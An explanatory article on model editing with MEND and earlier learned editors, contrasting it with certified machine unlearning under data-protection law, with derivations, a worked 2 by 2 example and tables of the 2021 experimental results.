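# Model editing with MEND and the practical performance of certified unlearning

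## How editing a model differs from unlearning data

Model editing and machine unlearning are two ways of changing a machine learning model after training. Model editing changes the model's output on chosen inputs, and on paraphrases of them, while leaving its other behaviour alone. Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from the model. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), an editing method that turns one corrected example into a direct change to a language model's weights. Certified unlearning adds a mathematical proof that the result is statistically close to what a procedure without access to the unwanted data would have produced. Because both fields deal with things a model should no longer output, such as a wrong or private fact, people can easily mistake success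 in one for success in the other.

### Weights, loss, gradients and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and its weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that chain. A large language model, which assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, has billions of weights. Nobody can find a single weight that holds a given fact, because each fact is spread over many weights, and those same weights help store many other facts.

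Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's output is on an example. For language models the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step changes every weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss, and training repeats this many times on successive examples. Because each step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, one document's contribution affects every later update. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), an expert report commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, lists this as one reason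 why deletion from a model is hard.

Fine-tuning means resuming this process on a finished model, usually with far less data than the original training used.

### The editing problem

The MEND paper gives the example of an outdated fact. A language model trained in 2019 might still rate Theresa May a likelier answer than Boris Johnson to the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" An editor takes a single pair, the question and the answer the model should now give, and returns a new set of weights.

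Mitchell and colleagues call an editor reliable if the edited model gives the new answer to the edit input. Generality means the new answer carries over to related inputs, such as "Who is the UK PM?". Locality means the output barely changes on unrelated inputs, such as a question about which team Messi plays for. To measure locality, they sample inputs at random and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities before and after the edit. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different.

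Edit success combines reliability and generality. It is the share of inputs, including both the edit input and its paraphrases, for which the edited model's most probable answer is the new one. If a test consists of the prime minister question and nine rewordings, and the edited model names Johnson on eight of the ten, edit success is 80%. It does not measure locality. An editor that made the model answer "Boris Johnson" to every question would score 100%, so edit success means little without a locality result.

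Editing a model by fine-tuning it on only the corrected example tends to cause overfitting. Unrelated answers change, which harms locality, while answers to paraphrases of the edited question may not change, which harms generality. Continuing to train on the original data alongside the edit protects locality better, but it requires keeping the full training set and still lacked generality in Mitchell and colleagues' experiments. MEND starts with the same fine-tuning gradient and passes it through small trained networks that turn it into a more targeted change.

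All of these measures evaluate the model's answers. Editing doesn't require identifying the training documents that produced the old answer, and an editor's scores would be the same whether or not traces of those documents remained in the weights.

### The unlearning problem

An unlearning request divides the training documents into a forget set to remove and a retain set to keep. Success is usually judged against a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two retraining runs on identical data can produce different weights. The comparison should therefore be between probability distributions over models. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) define exact unlearning as equality of those distributions, and they add that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not establish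 it.

Some researchers try to make a language model forget a whole topic, such as Harry Potter in one well-known case. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem, and its guarantee covers only particular training examples.

The usual motive in this literature is data protection law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) entitles people to have their personal data erased on several grounds, such as withdrawal of consent. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. Article 16 gives a separate right to have inaccurate data corrected. According to the EDPB (2026), the board of Europe's data protection regulators, the right to erasure is among the most frequently exercised data rights, and 32 authorities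 took part in a joint enforcement action on it during 2025.

How far these rights reach into a trained model remains unsettled. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) report that retraining on corrected data is widely considered the most compliant response, but that opinions conflict on whether a person can demand it. Some legal scholars hold that Article 17 supports such a demand. The French regulator, CNIL, concludes that a company may in principle refuse because retraining is very expensive. A cheap method that could credibly claim to remove the data would weaken that argument, so the technical work has some legal relevance.

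Unlearning methods that aim to avoid full retraining are exact, certified or heuristic. The best-known exact method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, and Aggregated training), splits the data into shards and trains a sub-model on each. When data is deleted, only the sub-models trained on it need retraining. But the developer must adopt SISA before training, so it cannot be applied to a language model that has already been trained. Lizzo and Heck (2026) add in *Unlearning in LLMs* that even partial retraining takes a prohibitive amount of compute at billions of parameters.

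Heuristic methods work on the finished model. They fine-tune it further on the retain set, or take steps that raise the loss on the forget set, and then rely on tests to show that something has gone. Nothing in the method itself guarantees removal. Certified methods also start from the finished model, but they change it in a controlled way, often with added random noise, so that a proof can cover the outcome. (Some papers call both groups "approximate", which hides the difference that matters most here.)

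A certificate has two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), which bound how well any test can distinguish the unlearned model from one produced without the forget set. Roughly, ε limits how many times more probable any outcome can be under one procedure than under the other, and δ allows a small additional probability beyond that limit. Smaller values give a stronger guarantee, and retraining from scratch without the forget set achieves zero on both. Dolgova and Stich (2026) stress in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that the certificate does not guarantee a useful model. For example, overwriting every weight with random numbers would also achieve zero on both parameters, but the resulting model would be useless.

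### One address, two requests

Suppose a language model's training data include a web page listing Anna Berg's home address as 14 Harbour Street, and the model gives this address to anyone who asks. She has since moved to 3 Mill Lane.

To edit the model, the developer supplies the question "Where does Anna Berg live?" and the new answer, 3 Mill Lane. The edited model should also give the new answer to "What is Anna Berg's home address?", while its answers about other people's addresses should stay the same. In unlearning, the web page is the forget set, and the goal is to obtain the model that training without the page would have produced. Nobody specifies what that model should answer, so it might decline to answer or invent a street.

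*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines both goals formally. On the chosen inputs, an edited model must give the new answer, while an unlearned model must give anything except the old one. On all other inputs, both should behave like the original. By these definitions the goals are similar, and an editor could meet the unlearning condition by making the model refuse to answer. However, the paper also names retraining without the forget set as the ideal that unlearning should approximate, which requires much more than refusing to answer questions about Harbour Street.

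Even if the edit works perfectly, so that every paraphrase yields 3 Mill Lane and no unrelated answer changes, the old page may still influence the model. Given the page's opening lines, the model might reproduce the rest word for word, including the old address. It might rate 14 Harbour Street as a far more likely home for Anna Berg than a random address in the same town. It might also still give her name when asked "Who lives at 14 Harbour Street?" The editing scores could easily miss this question, since it is neither a paraphrase of the edit input nor likely to appear in a random sample of unrelated questions. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that suppressing an output is no replacement for removing training data, because the information can remain in the parameters and affect what the model produces.

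The perfect edit also fails as unlearning for a more basic reason. Unless the new address appears in the retain set, a retrained model has no source for it and would almost never produce it. The edited model gives the new address, as intended, so one question is enough to tell the two models apart. Certified unlearning requires them to be nearly indistinguishable.

In the opposite case, a developer deletes the page and retrains the model from scratch. By the usual standard, this unlearns the page perfectly, but it doesn't teach the model Anna Berg's correct address. The model may even still produce the old one. Bogen and colleagues note that a model can generate a particular phone number after all data associated with it has been removed, by generalising from other numbers. For a full street address, a second copy that nobody found, perhaps in an old club newsletter, seems a more likely cause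 than a lucky guess.

A model retrained from scratch without a passage can still reproduce it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages whose second half the model could complete exactly from the first. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) They deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments in the remaining data explained many of these, and some passages were predictable, like a counting sequence. When the filter also caught partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. The 40% figure is therefore mostly evidence that forget sets can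 be drawn too narrowly, and much weaker evidence that models can reconstruct arbitrary text from nothing. In either case, a proof of removal covers only the documents in the forget set, so a person who files an erasure request may find that the model can still produce the deleted text.

The law provides for both rectification and erasure, but these don't correspond exactly to editing and unlearning. Rectification resembles editing, except that Shrishak describes it as erasure followed by the inclusion of new data. By that definition, an edit that leaves a person's old address recoverable is incomplete, because it adds the new data without erasing the old.

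Researchers disagree about how closely model editing and unlearning are related. Li and colleagues treat unlearning as a special case of editing. Bogen and colleagues class model editing as output suppression and doubt that suppression should be called unlearning. Xu and colleagues take what seems the most workable position, which is that an edit replaces an association and supports a claim of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for leftover influence of the old one.

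### Large models without a guarantee, small models with one

Mitchell and colleagues proposed MEND as a way to patch a model's errors and outdated facts, and it does not guarantee the removal of training data. In 2021 it could already change answers in models with more than 10 billion parameters, after less than a day of preparation on a single graphics processor.

Certified unlearning has worked at a very different scale. Koloskova and colleagues wrote that their 2025 method was, to their knowledge, the first with a certificate for arbitrary neural networks. Earlier proofs needed assumptions about the loss that practical networks rarely meet. Dolgova and Stich used MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images, in their 2026 experiments, and they describe the practical scalability of certified methods as still limited for very large models. Bogen and colleagues observe that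 nearly all methods with such proofs come from supervised learning, where a model picks from a fixed list of labels, and do not carry over directly to models that generate text.

Model editing has been shown to be practical on larger models than certified unlearning has, and the difference in what each must achieve may partly explain the gap. An editor has to get an answer right, whereas a certified method has to rule out every test that could reveal the forget set. Success in editing huge models therefore may not mean that certified unlearning will reach the same scale. How much the editing results tell us about removal depends on what counts as success, and on how well editors do by their own measures after thousands of edits.

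## How MEND computes an edit

To make an edit, the developer first chooses which of the model's weight matrices MEND may change. For each matrix, MEND computes the fine-tuning gradient on the corrected example, passes a compressed form of the gradient through a small trained network, and subtracts the result from the matrix. The small network is a hypernetwork, meaning that it outputs a change to another network's weights. Without the compression, the hypernetwork would be far larger than the language model.

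### Why the full gradient is too large

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix with d rows and d columns turns a list of d numbers (a vector) into another list of d numbers, and each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. With d = 10,000, the matrix has d², or 100 million, entries, and its gradient has just as many.

The simplest network that could turn this gradient into an edit is a linear map, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. It needs one parameter for each input-output pair. If the edit could be any d by d matrix, the map would have d² inputs and d² outputs, and therefore d⁴ parameters, which is ten thousand trillion when d is 10,000.

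Restricting the editor to rank-1 edits makes its output much smaller. A rank-1 matrix is the outer product of two vectors, so its entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the first vector times the j-th number of the second. The editor only has to produce these two vectors, each of length d, so it has 2d outputs instead of d². But the input is still the whole gradient, so the linear map needs d² × 2d = 2d³ parameters. For d = 10,000, that is two trillion parameters, or 20,000 times the number of weights in the matrix it edits.

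### The gradient as a product of two vectors

The input can shrink in the same way, because the gradient for a single input vector already has rank 1. Write u for the vector that enters the layer and y = Wu for the vector that leaves it. The i-th output is

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁u₁ + Wᵢ₂u₂ + … + Wᵢ_d u_d.

The weight Wᵢⱼ appears only in the output yᵢ. If Wᵢⱼ rises slightly, yᵢ rises by uⱼ times that amount. Let δᵢ be the rate at which the loss rises as yᵢ rises. By the chain rule, the gradient's entry for Wᵢⱼ is the product of these two rates, δᵢuⱼ. The whole gradient is therefore the outer product δuᵀ, where the raised T means that u is written as a row. The 20,000 numbers in δ and u determine all 100 million entries of the gradient.

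Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, already produces these two vectors. It first runs the model forwards on the example, which yields u, and then works backwards from the loss, which yields δ. MEND's hypernetwork takes the two vectors as input instead of the full matrix, which is the "gradient decomposition" in the method's name. It returns two new vectors of the same lengths, ũ and δ̃, whose outer product is the edit. A linear map from 2d numbers to 2d numbers needs 4d² parameters, or 400 million, which is 5,000 times fewer than before.

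A language model applies the same matrix at every token of a text, so an edit example of 12 tokens produces 12 pairs of vectors, and its gradient is the sum of 12 outer products. MEND transforms each pair separately and adds up the results. It handles several simultaneous corrections the same way. A real edit can therefore have a rank above 1, but the rank is still very low compared with d.

### The editor network and the update

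MEND joins u and δ into one vector z of length 2d and computes

h = z + σ(s₁ ⊙ (U₁V₁z + b) + o₁)

g(z) = h + σ(s₂ ⊙ U₂V₂h + o₂)

The first half of g(z) is ũ and the second half is δ̃. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each line adds a correction to its input, so the network learns to adjust a gradient rather than build an edit from scratch.

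Using the products U₁V₁ and U₂V₂ in place of full 2d by 2d matrices further reduces the number of parameters. V compresses the 2d numbers to a smaller set of r numbers, and U expands them back to 2d. If r is 1,000, each product has 40 million parameters instead of 400 million, and for a fixed r the count grows in proportion to d instead of d².

Large language models consist of many layers with the same structure, so their matrices come in only a few shapes. MEND trains one set of U, V and b for each shape and uses it for every edited matrix of that shape. Gradients in early and late layers can need different treatment, so each edited matrix also has its own scales s₁ and s₂ and offsets o₁ and o₂. These are short vectors that add few parameters.

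The new matrix is then

W̃ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ,

where the step size α is a single number that MEND learns for each edited matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning takes the step W − α δuᵀ with an α that somebody chooses by hand. MEND's update has the same form with different vectors in it.

By design, an untrained MEND performs something close to a fine-tuning step, which is a poor edit but far better than a random change of weights. Training starts with U₁ and U₂ at zero and V₁ and V₂ at small random values, so both corrections are zero and g(z) equals z. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, describe this starting point as the exact identity on the normalised gradient factors. If V₁ and V₂ also started at zero, neither U nor V would ever receive a gradient, and the corrections could never depend on the input.

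MEND also normalises the editor's inputs, because the entries of u and δ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude and training is slow when a few large inputs dominate the rest. It shifts and rescales each entry to have mean zero and variance one across the editor's training examples. In the 2021 experiments, edits got worse without either of these two measures.

### A 2 by 2 example

A two-dimensional example shows why changing the vectors helps. Suppose a layer's matrix W is the identity, so its output equals its input. The first number in each input represents the question's topic, and the second represents something that many questions share, such as their grammatical form. The edit example gives the layer the input u = (1, 2), an unrelated question gives (0, 1), and a paraphrase of the edit question gives (1, 0). For the edit example, backpropagation gives δ = (0.5, −1), so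 the loss would fall if the first output went down and the second went up.

The raw gradient is

δuᵀ = [0.5, 1; −1, −2],

with a semicolon between the rows. Suppose that a trained editor, after normalising its inputs, returned ũ = (1, 0) and δ̃ = (0.4, −0.8). (These numbers are picked by hand for the illustration.) The transformed gradient is

δ̃ũᵀ = [0.4, 0; −0.8, 0].

Subtracting each from W with a step size of 1 gives these outputs:

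| Input | Before | After the raw step | After the transformed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), edit question | (1, 2) | (−1.5, 7) | (0.6, 2.8) |
| (0, 1), unrelated question | (0, 1) | (−1, 3) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0), paraphrase | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The raw step moves the unrelated output from (0, 1) to (−1, 3). The transformed step leaves it exactly where it was.

For any input x, the raw step changes the output by −α δ(uᵀx), where uᵀx is the sum of the products of matching entries of u and x. This sum is 5 for the edit question, 2 for the unrelated one and 1 for the paraphrase, so the unrelated output moves 40% as far as the edited output, and the paraphrase output only 20% as far. A smaller step size α doesn't help, because it shrinks all three changes by the same factor. This is a small example of how plain fine-tuning overfits, changing outputs too much for unrelated inputs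 and too little for paraphrases.

With ũ in place of u, the overlaps are 1, 0 and 1, so the output for the paraphrase now moves exactly as far as the output for the edit question. The transformed step moves the edit question's output by (−0.4, 0.8), less than the raw step's (−2.5, 5), but a step size of 6.25 would make them equal and still leave the unrelated output unchanged. This is one reason to learn the step size α along with the other parameters.

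In a real model, no single entry neatly represents the topic of a question, and many unrelated inputs will partly overlap with any ũ. Later layers also alter the effect of the change in ways that this calculation leaves out. MEND has to learn good vectors by training on many examples.

### Training the editor

At ICLR 2022, Mitchell and colleagues described the training as an inner loop that makes an edit and an outer loop that checks it. Each training record has a correction, a rewording of its question with the same answer, and an unrelated input. In their example, the correction is "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", the rewording is "The prime minister of the UK is currently who?", and the unrelated input is the question about Messi's team.

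The inner loop applies the current editor to the correction and produces an edited model. The outer loop then computes two losses. The edit loss,

L_e = −log p_edited(new answer | rewording),

is small if the edited model gives the new answer to the rewording. Testing on a rewording penalises an editor that overfits to the correction's exact wording. The locality loss,

L_loc = KL(p_original(· | unrelated input) ‖ p_edited(· | unrelated input)),

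is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's probabilities and the edited model's on the unrelated input. The total is 0.1 × L_e + L_loc, and the MEND paper uses the weight 0.1 throughout.

Suppose the edited model gives "Boris Johnson" a probability of 1% on the rewording. The edit loss is then 4.6, which this weight reduces to 0.46 in the total. At 50%, the edit loss is 0.69 and adds about 0.07. Now suppose the original model gave Barcelona 80% and Paris Saint-Germain 20% for the Messi question, and the edit shifted this to 60% and 40%. The model's top answer is still Barcelona, but the divergence is about 0.09, already more than the edit loss adds at 50%. The edit loss therefore dominates the total at first, but once edits mostly work, even modest side effects add more to the total than a further gain in confidence can remove.

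Backpropagation carries the total loss back through the edited model to the edited weights, and then to the hypernetwork's parameters. Training updates only the hypernetwork and the step sizes, so each record starts from the language model's original weights. MEND therefore learns to edit one model in one particular state. Mazzia and colleagues point out that its performance deteriorates as successive edits move the weights away from that state.

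Training runs the language model forwards and backwards for each record, so most of the memory and time goes into the large model, although only the small networks are learning. According to *EMSEdit* (2025), a later editor, MALMEN, separates backpropagation through the language model from backpropagation through the hypernetwork to reduce memory use, and another, RLEdit, adapts the training to sequences of edits. Applying a trained MEND takes much less computation than training it, since it requires only one forward and one backward pass on the correction, a pass through the small networks, and a subtraction. The developer no longer needs a paraphrase or an unrelated question at this stage.

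Because the editor learns only from these records, they determine which questions it treats as part of an edit. In Mitchell and colleagues' talk, "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" is within the scope of the prime minister edit, while "Who is the UK deputy PM?" is outside it. The second question shares nearly all its words with the correction, and its answer is presumably much harder to preserve than the answer to a question about football. If the unrelated questions in the training records were all remote from the edit, the editor would have few examples from which to learn this distinction.

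### Two earlier learned editors

MEND was the third well-known attempt to learn how to edit models. The earlier two divide the work between the language model and the editor quite differently, and their drawbacks explain much of MEND's design.

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, kept the editor simple and trained the model instead. Their editor is ordinary gradient descent on the corrected example, which stops as soon as the model prefers the desired answer to every alternative, or after a set number of steps (ten in their first experiments). Their training procedure adjusts the model's own weights so that this crude editor works well on them. It minimises

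L_base + c_edit × L_edit + c_loc × L_loc.

L_base is the loss on the model's original task. L_edit is zero if gradient descent reaches the desired answer within the allowed steps. Otherwise, it measures how far the desired answer still trails the best alternative. L_loc is a divergence between the outputs before and after the edit, as in MEND. The procedure also learns the step size.

The drawback is that the model itself needs special training before anyone can edit it. On CIFAR-10, this made training about 2.5 times slower, even though edits changed only one group of layers. For the much larger ImageNet dataset, Sinitsin and colleagues fine-tuned already trained image classifiers in under 48 hours on a single graphics processor. Each edit then took less than 150 milliseconds.

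Special training can also make the model worse at its original job. On CIFAR-10, an edit to a normally trained network changed the error rate on the test images by 1.77 percentage points on average. Researchers call this side effect drawdown. With a light weight on locality, Sinitsin and colleagues' training cut drawdown to 0.86 points and left the unedited network's error rate almost unchanged, at 6.31% against 6.3%. With a weight ten times as heavy, drawdown fell to 0.65 points, but the unedited network's error rate rose to 7.19%. A developer can accept that tradeoff for an image classifier trained in an afternoon. It is harder to justify the extra training and the risk to other abilities for a large language model. The method also ran out of memory when Mitchell and colleagues tried it on a language model with 3 billion parameters.

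De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, left the model alone and trained a hypernetwork, as MEND does. Their KnowledgeEditor reads the text of the edit: the question, the model's current answer and the desired one. An LSTM, a type of network that processes text word by word, condenses this into a vector. Five small networks then turn that vector into the ingredients of an update for each weight matrix,

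ΔW = k × (M ⊙ G + B).

G is the full gradient for the desired answer, M is a rank-1 mask that rescales each entry of G, B is a rank-1 matrix that the editor adds, and k is a number between 0 and 1 that can scale down the whole update. Without the gradient, De Cao and colleagues' editor took about ten times as long to learn fact-checking edits and never reached acceptable accuracy on question answering.

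Despite their different formulas, KnowledgeEditor and MEND can produce similar edits. If a single pair of vectors produces the gradient δuᵀ, multiplying it entry by entry with a rank-1 mask abᵀ gives (a ⊙ δ)(b ⊙ u)ᵀ, which is another outer product. In the 2 by 2 example, a mask that multiplies the left column by a constant and the right column by almost zero would produce nearly the same edit as MEND. KnowledgeEditor derives one mask per matrix from the text of the edit and applies it to the gradient of the whole example. MEND is more flexible because it computes new vectors for each token from the gradient's own factors, so it can adapt to how the model being edited processes the sentence.

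KnowledgeEditor's hypernetwork is also large relative to the models it edited. It has 54 million parameters for BERT, a language model with 110 million, and 67 million for BART, which has 139 million. Training it on four graphics processors took about one day for BERT and three days for BART. Preparing MEND takes less than a day on a single processor for models about a hundred times as large, but the hardware is newer, so the comparison is rough.

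De Cao and colleagues treat locality as a limit, whereas MEND uses a weighted sum. They require the divergence between old and new outputs on other inputs to stay below a margin, and during training they cut the margin by a fifth each time the editor succeeds on more than 90% of edits. They also tested limiting the distance between old and new weights instead. The edits still succeeded, but the edited models kept only 45% of their other predictions on fact-checking and 47% on question answering, compared with 98% and 99% under the limit on outputs. A small change in the weights can evidently change most of a model's answers. This supports MEND's choice to measure locality by the model's outputs, at least for an editor meant to control outputs.

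### What the losses compare

No term in MEND's losses involves the language model's training documents or a retrained model. The difference between editing and unlearning therefore arises in MEND's training, before any edit is evaluated.

The edit loss depends only on the probability of the new answer. If the edited model gives Anna Berg's new address a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1, whether the other 10% is spread over thousands of streets or goes almost entirely to her old address. Editable Neural Networks does compare the new answer with its alternatives, but only to make sure that the new one is the most probable.

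The locality loss can conflict with unlearning because it compares the edited model with the original one, which learned from the page to be forgotten. If the opening lines of that page appeared among the unrelated inputs in training, the loss would be lowest when the edited model continued them exactly as the original did, including the old address. Unlearning would normally require the model to stop producing that continuation.

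After an edit, a layer's output for an input x is Wx − α δ̃(ũᵀx), so the output is unchanged whenever ũᵀx = 0. In the 2 by 2 example, the edit doesn't change the right-hand column of W, so anything the training documents contributed to that column is still there. An editor with good locality preserves as much of the matrix's behaviour as it can.

The two earlier editors are the same in this respect. KnowledgeEditor's limit also uses the original model as its reference. The base loss in Editable Neural Networks uses the original training data, but its role is to keep the model performing well on that data. Training an editor for removal would require a different target. The obvious one is a retrained model's output, but someone would first have to retrain models to supply the examples.

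## The 2021 experiments with MEND on models of up to 11 billion parameters

In 2021, Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on three language models with fewer than 140 million parameters and four with 2.7 to 11 billion, which were then among the largest that anyone could download. On the four large models, MEND achieved an edit success of 81% to 89% and did little damage to other outputs, but ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well on the largest one.

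### Datasets and measures

The first dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of short questions about named people, places and things. In one record, the edit is "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?" with the answer "South America", and the paraphrase is "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?". The paraphrases come from machine-translating each question into another language and back. The new answers are plausible alternatives from the top-ranked predictions of a small question-answering model, and they need not be true.

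FEVER contains factual claims for a model to label true or false. In the MEND experiments, the new label for each edit is chosen at random with equal odds, so one edit requires the model to label as true the claim that Nepal borders France. An editor that did nothing would therefore score about 50%.

For models that generate text, Mitchell and colleagues built a third dataset of about 68,000 Wikipedia passages from the Wikitext collection. The edited model has to continue each passage with ten tokens generated by distilGPT-2, a small language model. Instead of a paraphrase, the test uses the same passage with up to half of its tokens cut from the start. The unedited model would score almost zero, since its own continuation matches the target in fewer than 1% of cases.

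All three datasets test whether an editor can make a model give a more or less arbitrary answer. This is a reasonable test of control over the model's outputs, but few of the edits resemble corrections of real mistakes.

Drawdown is the fall in accuracy on other questions or claims or, for generated text, the rise in perplexity. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means that this uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. For the large models, Mitchell and colleagues measured drawdown on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, because these are closer to the models' training data. For the small models, they used the same datasets as for the edits.

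A drawdown near zero is weaker evidence of locality than it appears, because accuracy doesn't change when one wrong answer replaces another or when new errors and lucky corrections cancel out. In earlier work by De Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning all layers of BART on a single zsRE edit preserved only 68% of the model's other predictions but lowered its accuracy by just 4.5%.

### Large models

Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with four other editors, all restricted to the same weight matrices near the end of each stack of layers. Plain fine-tuning repeats gradient steps on the corrected example until the new answer is the most probable, up to 100 steps. A second version adds MEND's locality loss, which requires access to the editing dataset during the edit. The other two were KnowledgeEditor and Editable Neural Networks, but the latter needed too much memory to run on models of this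 size.

Each cell below gives edit success, then drawdown. The GPT models were tested on Wikitext edits, so their drawdown is in points of perplexity. The T5 models were tested on zsRE edits, so their drawdown is a fraction of accuracy.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with locality loss | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 0.55 / 0.195 | 0.40 / 0.026 | 0.00 / 0.137 | 0.81 / 0.057 |
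| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.80 / 0.125 | 0.36 / 0.109 | 0.01 / 0.068 | 0.88 / 0.031 |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | 0.58 / <0.001 | 0.55 / <0.001 | 0.03 / <0.001 | 0.88 / 0.001 |
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | 0.87 / <0.001 | 0.85 / <0.001 | 0.04 / <0.001 | 0.89 / <0.001 |

MEND has the highest edit success on every model. Its advantage is clearest on GPT-Neo, where it beats fine-tuning by 26 percentage points with less than a third of the drawdown. On the question-answering task, fine-tuning lost points partly because some rephrasings of the edited question still got a different answer. MEND had an advantage here because it was trained on rephrasings from the same translation program. The benefit probably carries over to natural wording, because De Cao and colleagues found that their own editor did slightly better on paraphrases written by people than on machine-made ones.

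MEND's lead over fine-tuning is much smaller on the bigger model of each family, at 8 points on GPT-J and 2 on T5-XXL, the only model in the experiments with more than 10 billion parameters. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that MEND is the only method that successfully edits the largest public GPT and T5 models. That conclusion is defensible for GPT-J, since fine-tuning caused four times as much drawdown as MEND. It is hard to see how it holds for T5-XXL, where fine-tuning reached 87% with no more measurable damage than MEND.

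A gap of 2 points may not be real, because every experiment used a single random seed and the scores come from the validation set, part of which also determined when to stop training the editor. MEND's reported edit success with BART on zsRE is 0.98 in one comparison and above 0.99 in another. On T5-XXL, MEND still needed less computation per edit, since it takes one step where fine-tuning may take many.

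The drawdown on T5 is tiny and nearly the same for all four editors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this is because the T5 models had not finished learning to answer questions. These models first learned to fill gaps in text and were later fine-tuned on question answering. An edit is a question with a short answer, so it may give the model a little more practice at the task and offset some of the harm. If so, the same edits might have harmed a fully trained model more, and the T5 figures can't show that MEND protects other knowledge better than fine-tuning does.

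KnowledgeEditor's poor performance is surprising because it scored 0.98 on zsRE when the model was BART. Mitchell and colleagues suspect the cause is its rank-1 mask and offset, which stay the same for every token and may be too simple to produce a ten-token continuation. MEND's edits can have a rank of 10 or even 100. This difference would help explain the failures on Wikitext, where KnowledgeEditor scored only 0.25 even on a small model. It explains the T5 results less well, because T5 had to learn the same kind of short answers as BART. Either the method works poorly on large models, or its settings, which De Cao and colleagues had developed for much smaller models, were wrong for these.

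### Small models and ablations

On the small models, where memory is no obstacle, Editable Neural Networks matched MEND on two tasks and beat it on the third.

| Model and dataset | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with locality loss | Editable Neural Networks | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, FEVER | 0.76 / <0.001 | 0.64 / <0.001 | 0.99 / 0.003 | 0.95 / 0.004 | >0.99 / <0.001 |
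| BART, zsRE | 0.96 / <0.001 | 0.89 / <0.001 | 0.99 / <0.001 | 0.98 / <0.001 | 0.98 / 0.002 |
| distilGPT-2, Wikitext | 0.29 / 0.938 | 0.17 / 0.059 | 0.93 / 0.094 | 0.25 / 0.595 | 0.86 / 0.225 |

On Wikitext, Editable Neural Networks had higher edit success than MEND and less than half the drawdown. It used a single gradient step per edit, a simplification Mitchell and colleagues made to save computation. Retraining a model to be editable therefore seems to work at least as well as training a separate editor for it, provided that retraining is feasible and it is acceptable that the model's answers may shift before any edit. MEND's advantages are that it works at both scales with the same settings and leaves the model unchanged until someone makes an edit.

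Mitchell and colleagues ran ablations on the two smallest set-ups for generation and question answering, removing parts of MEND one at a time. Without normalised inputs, edit success on Wikitext dropped from 0.86 to 0.02. When the editor started from random weights instead of the plain gradient, edit success dropped to 0.27 and training took about ten times as long. On zsRE, the same two changes lowered success by only a few points, to 0.97 and 0.94, so testing on short answers alone would have made both features look almost optional.

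Sharing one editor among matrices of the same shape gave the same edit success on Wikitext as using a separate editor for each matrix, with slightly higher drawdown (0.225 against 0.195).

A lighter variant of MEND transforms only the shorter of the gradient's two vectors. On Wikitext, its success was 0.80, but its drawdown was 0.593, more than twice that of the full editor. It did better on zsRE, with a success of 0.98 and a drawdown of 0.002. Mitchell and colleagues took these results as a good sign for models with more than 100 billion parameters, in which the two vectors together can have nearly 100,000 entries while the shorter has about 10,000. They reported the variant only for distilGPT-2 and BART, so they were extrapolating from models about a thousand times smaller.

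### Many edits at once

A developer who maintains a model will usually have more than one mistake to fix. Mitchell and colleagues tested batches of up to 125 simultaneous zsRE edits on BART, which has 139 million parameters, but not on the large models. They trained a separate editor for each batch size. In the instructions for the code, Mitchell explains that a run with five edits uses batches of six examples, five for the edits and one for measuring drawdown.

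| Simultaneous edits | MEND: success | MEND: drawdown | Editable Neural Networks: success | Editable Neural Networks: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.99 | <0.001 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.007 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 0.011 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.012 | 0.11 | 0.006 |

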